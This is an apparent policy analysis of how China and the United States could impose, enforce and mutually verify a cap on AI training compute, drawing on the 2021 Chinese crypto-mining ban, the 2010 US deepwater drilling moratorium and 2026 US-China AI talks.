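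Recent administrations have used the Defense Production Act mostly to increase supply. In October 2026 President Trump invoked it to finance oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In February the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) predicted that this would cause a massive legal fight. Anthropic refused, and the government instead declared it a supply-chain risk, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as a procurement blacklist. The legal site Lawfare noted during the dispute that Congress designed the act's compulsory powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that their reach depends on exactly what the government demands.

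Emergency economic powers cover transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so they are poorly suited to a domestic cap. Export licensing has a similar limit, except that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. BIS could therefore require a licence before foreign engineers worked on very large runs. A developer could avoid the requirement by using only citizens and permanent residents, so it would slow some projects without capping any.

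The president could also approve a voluntary agreement among developers under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects participants from antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues mention that such an agreement could set a pace for the growth of training runs. This would be the quickest American route if the companies wanted it, but a company that stayed out would not be bound by it.

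The current White House has shown no wish to use any of these powers for a cap. Two advisers, David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing in its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But the clause limits only what agencies can do under one section of the order, and it would not prevent Trump from signing a different one.

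The courts might block a US compute cap. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks because Congress had not given him the power. Since 2022 the court has also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic importance. A general power to "allocate" facilities may not be clear enough to support a cap on an industry growing as fast as AI.

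### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The best test of Chinese enforcement is the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Mining, in which specialised computers compete to earn digital coins, uses a lot of electricity and expensive chips, as AI training does. Before the ban, China was the world's biggest miner, with 46 per cent of the Bitcoin network's computing power in April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

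On 21 May a State Council committee called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and provinces acted before any detailed national rules existed. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy targets, had already promised to close its mines and opened a hotline for tip-offs. On 18 June Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. The NDRC and other agencies published their joint notice on 24 September, after most of the big sites had closed.

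Electricity records and tip-offs exposed the large cryptocurrency mines. To find smaller ones, officials checked internet traffic, because miners have to stay in contact with the pools that combine their work. In Zhejiang, investigators screened 4,699 suspicious internet addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 organisations suspected of using public resources to mine. This suggests that some public employees were hiding machines from the state.

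The effect was immediate. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, which anyone can estimate from public data, fell by about half between mid-May and early July. Cambridge's estimate of China's share dropped to zero in July but was back to about 22 per cent by September, and Cambridge suspected that miners had been disguising their location in the meantime. Its map relies on the internet addresses of pool customers, which miners can fake, so neither estimate of China's share is exact.

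Bitcoin mining in China later grew again. In November 2025 Reuters reported an estimate from the data service Hashrate Index that China had about 14 per cent of the network's computing power. Because the network had grown, this was about twice the computing power China had before the ban, though newer machines need far less electricity for the same computing power.

Some local officials also protected miners. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abusing his power to help a mining company. Officials there had disguised the mine with false reports and reclassified its electricity use in the statistics. The sentence is a strong warning to other officials, but the case also shows that a city's leaders could corrupt the records Beijing would use to enforce a compute cap.

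Frontier training is harder to spread across small sites than cryptocurrency mining, because a run needs thousands of chips with fast connections, while a miner can earn money with a few machines in a spare room. China's 2021 mining ban is therefore good evidence that Beijing could stop large training runs at known sites within weeks, but weaker evidence that it could stop smaller ones.

### The American halt to deepwater drilling

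The closest American counterpart is the 2010 halt to deepwater oil drilling. As in frontier AI, a few large companies were running expensive projects at a small number of conspicuous sites. The government wanted them to stop until it had better safety rules.

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new wells in more than 500 feet of water for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. The department already knew where they were because every operator held a federal lease and drilling permit. No operator appears to have drilled in secret.

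The order fared much worse in court. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied boats to the rigs, sued with other companies, and on 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the order. He found that the department had not justified treating every deepwater rig as an imminent danger because one had failed. An appeals court refused to restore the order while the case continued. Salazar issued a new suspension on 12 July, based on the rigs' equipment instead of the water's depth, and the first case became moot.

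Drilling mostly stayed idle during the 20 days between the two orders, because Salazar had immediately said he would issue a replacement and few companies wanted to restart a well only to stop again. He lifted the second suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early, but in practice the halt lasted longer because the department approved no comparable well until the end of February 2011. Feldman held the department in contempt for reimposing the halt, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2012.

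Compliance was therefore nearly complete and outlasted the formal order. Even if the industry won in court, it still needed drilling permits, which the government could withhold. American AI developers need no federal permit to train a model, so if a judge blocked a Commerce Department cap on training, they could resume the same day.

### The first ninety days of a 10^27 cap

If each government banned training runs above 10^27 operations, the ban would restrict American developers first. To complete a run of that size in 90 days, a developer would need about 370,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which would draw about 560 megawatts. Based on Epoch's figures, Stargate's site at Abilene could complete the run in about 33 days, while Huawei's at Horinger would need more than 13 months.

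| | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The State Council, or the NDRC with MIIT and the CAC, after a party decision | The president, under the Defense Production Act or a new statute |
| Who reports | Developers, cloud providers and provincial governments | Developers, cloud owners and chip sellers that BIS surveys |
| Likeliest source of a breach report | Electricity data, a cloud provider or an inspector | An employee, a cloud bill or a chip sale missing from an inventory |
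| Penalty | Loss of power or licence, detention of managers, party discipline | Court order; up to $10,000 and a year in prison under the act's Title I |
| Who can overturn it | The party leadership | Courts, Congress or a later president |

In the first week, Beijing would issue a notice and hold meetings to tell provincial governments and the largest developers what it expected. If the provinces moved as they did in 2021, they would begin inspecting sites within a month, starting with the 52 centres that MIIT counts as having more than 10,000 chips. Inspectors might arrive before the rules did, so a company could have to stop a run before anyone had decided whether its later training stages counted.

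By the second month, officials would have pledges from developers and job lists from cloud providers. They would use electricity data to choose which sites to visit and the providers' records to check what the chips were doing. The most plausible breaches would fall outside these checks. A developer might link several Chinese data centres, as Moonshot reportedly did for Kimi K3, or rent a large cluster in Johor. Beijing could order ByteDance to obey the cap abroad but would have to rely on ByteDance to report whether it had complied. Civilian records would not include military training runs.

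By day 90, the cap would probably hold at every large commercial site in China. Nobody outside the leadership could overturn the cap or a decision to exempt a favoured laboratory, which the leadership could make in secret.

In Washington, a president acting alone would sign an allocation order and have BIS send out a compulsory survey the same day, provided Congress had kept the Defense Production Act in force. Companies would have perhaps 30 days to answer, the period BIS proposed in 2024. Some would sue first, probably in Texas, where cryptocurrency miners defeated the Energy Department's survey that year. If the case moved as fast as the drilling dispute, a judge would block the cap around day 25, before the survey answers were due, and a narrower order would follow around day 45.

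A 20-day gap would be slightly too short for a run of 10^27 operations at Abilene, but long enough if the developer could train with 8-bit numbers throughout, which would halve the time. The developer could also do part of the run in the gap, save the model and wait for the appeal.

If the cap survived, a breach would be hard to hide. Oracle, Nvidia and the developer would each have records of the same chips, and hundreds of engineers might know the size of the run. Scher and Thiergart, though writing about treaties, think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. The fine is trivial, so the main deterrents would be prison for executives and a court order to stop, enforced through contempt proceedings.

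A statute would change the first ninety days more than any executive order could. Judges would be much less likely to block it. Congress could write the definitions and penalties itself, and could copy the Sanders and Casar bill, which would avoid a long wait for regulations by keeping the pause in force until the new department finishes its rules.

### Talks between the two governments

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They have repeatedly discussed AI, but neither government has announced a proposal to limit compute.

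Before Trump and Xi met in September, American and Chinese officials proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Trump and Xi then agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

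Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how each country tests models before release and how they communicate about serious incidents, without a commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A government could participate fully without disclosing any of its compute clusters.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain or when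 negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The one specific commitment shows the risk of relying on unwritten ones. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control without any specific military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

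VOA quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but also saying at the Shenzhen summit that "we have to be careful". At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad. If he enforced that, a domestic cap could cover more American compute, though he presented it as a way to keep investment at home.

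The demand for a limit comes mainly from Democrats. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants her party to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI development. Sanders, who had earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, said in December that he would revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority, which Democrats will not have.

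### Whose cap the other side would believe

China's main advantage is that its government can commit the whole state at once. When the leadership announces a policy, foreign governments don't have to wonder whether a court will overturn it, as they might with a US policy. They doubt instead whether Beijing will make exceptions, because it often gives instructions privately, as it did over Nvidia's H20 chips, and can withdraw them the same way. Outsiders could judge the effect of China's Bitcoin mining ban because Bitcoin's total computing power is public. There is no public record of the world's training runs, so foreign governments could not check a compute cap the same way.

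Secrecy would be harder to maintain in the United States. A company that challenged the cap would have to describe its effects in public court filings, reporters would look for exemptions, and employees could go to Congress. If the cap survived all this, Beijing would have good reason to think it was real, but would also know that the next president might end it, as Trump ended Biden's reporting order.

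Chinese officials already doubt that American agencies follow a single policy. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that the agencies have "different practices", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The ministry said the new chip rules violated understandings between Xi and Trump. After the midterms, the economist Guo Shan told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump had less room to deliver what he had promised. Even if Trump sincerely promised a cap, his word alone would be a weak assurance to Beijing.

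Many arms-control specialists would say that neither government's declaration is worth much unless the other side can check it. The history of biological weapons supports this view. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile and closed or converted its production sites. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet programme who later defected, said he and his colleagues did not believe the announcement. The 1972 treaty banning these weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it.

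The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress on limiting nuclear tests once they could measure each other's explosions. In 1974 they agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons each, a limit similar to a per-run compute cap. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, partly because of doubts about verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for rivals developing verification methods together.

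A similar exercise for AI could begin with inspectors at a few declared sites. They could not yet check declared jobs by rerunning them, because there is no computing facility that both sides trust. AI Frontiers describes more ordinary methods as promising, such as placing inspectors alongside staff and questioning employees about their work.

Governments also learn from the sacrifices a rival makes at home. If Washington made OpenAI abandon a run that had already used billions of dollars' worth of computing, or Beijing imprisoned an executive at a national champion, the other side would have evidence of enforcement without sending inspectors. It could see some of these sacrifices directly. When China refused to buy H200 chips, for example, the seller was American, so US officials could see that the orders had not come.

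But officials in Washington did not interpret that refusal as restraint. Bessent attributed it to an effort to build up China's own chip industry, and he is probably right. A sacrifice is good evidence that a government wants something badly, but the other side still has to work out what it wants. A sacrifice also proves little about sites the other side has never seen, which was the Soviet objection to Nixon.

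Satellite images and a few public acts that require sacrifice might be reasonably convincing evidence that a government is keeping to a cap of 10^27 operations, but not a cap of 10^25, which a much smaller hidden cluster could break. Declaring the 10^27 cap would be better evidence of restraint from Washington than from Beijing. Few sites in China could break it today, so Beijing would give up little, whereas American companies would give up runs that they could start at once.

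Some people doubt that Washington needs Beijing to cooperate or to believe in its cap. In the newsletter essay *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart allow that domestic regulation could be enough in the short term if export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead. In that case Washington would mainly need its own companies to believe in the cap. Those companies would be deciding whether to spend billions on clusters for larger runs, and they would have the same reason as Beijing to wonder what the next president would do.
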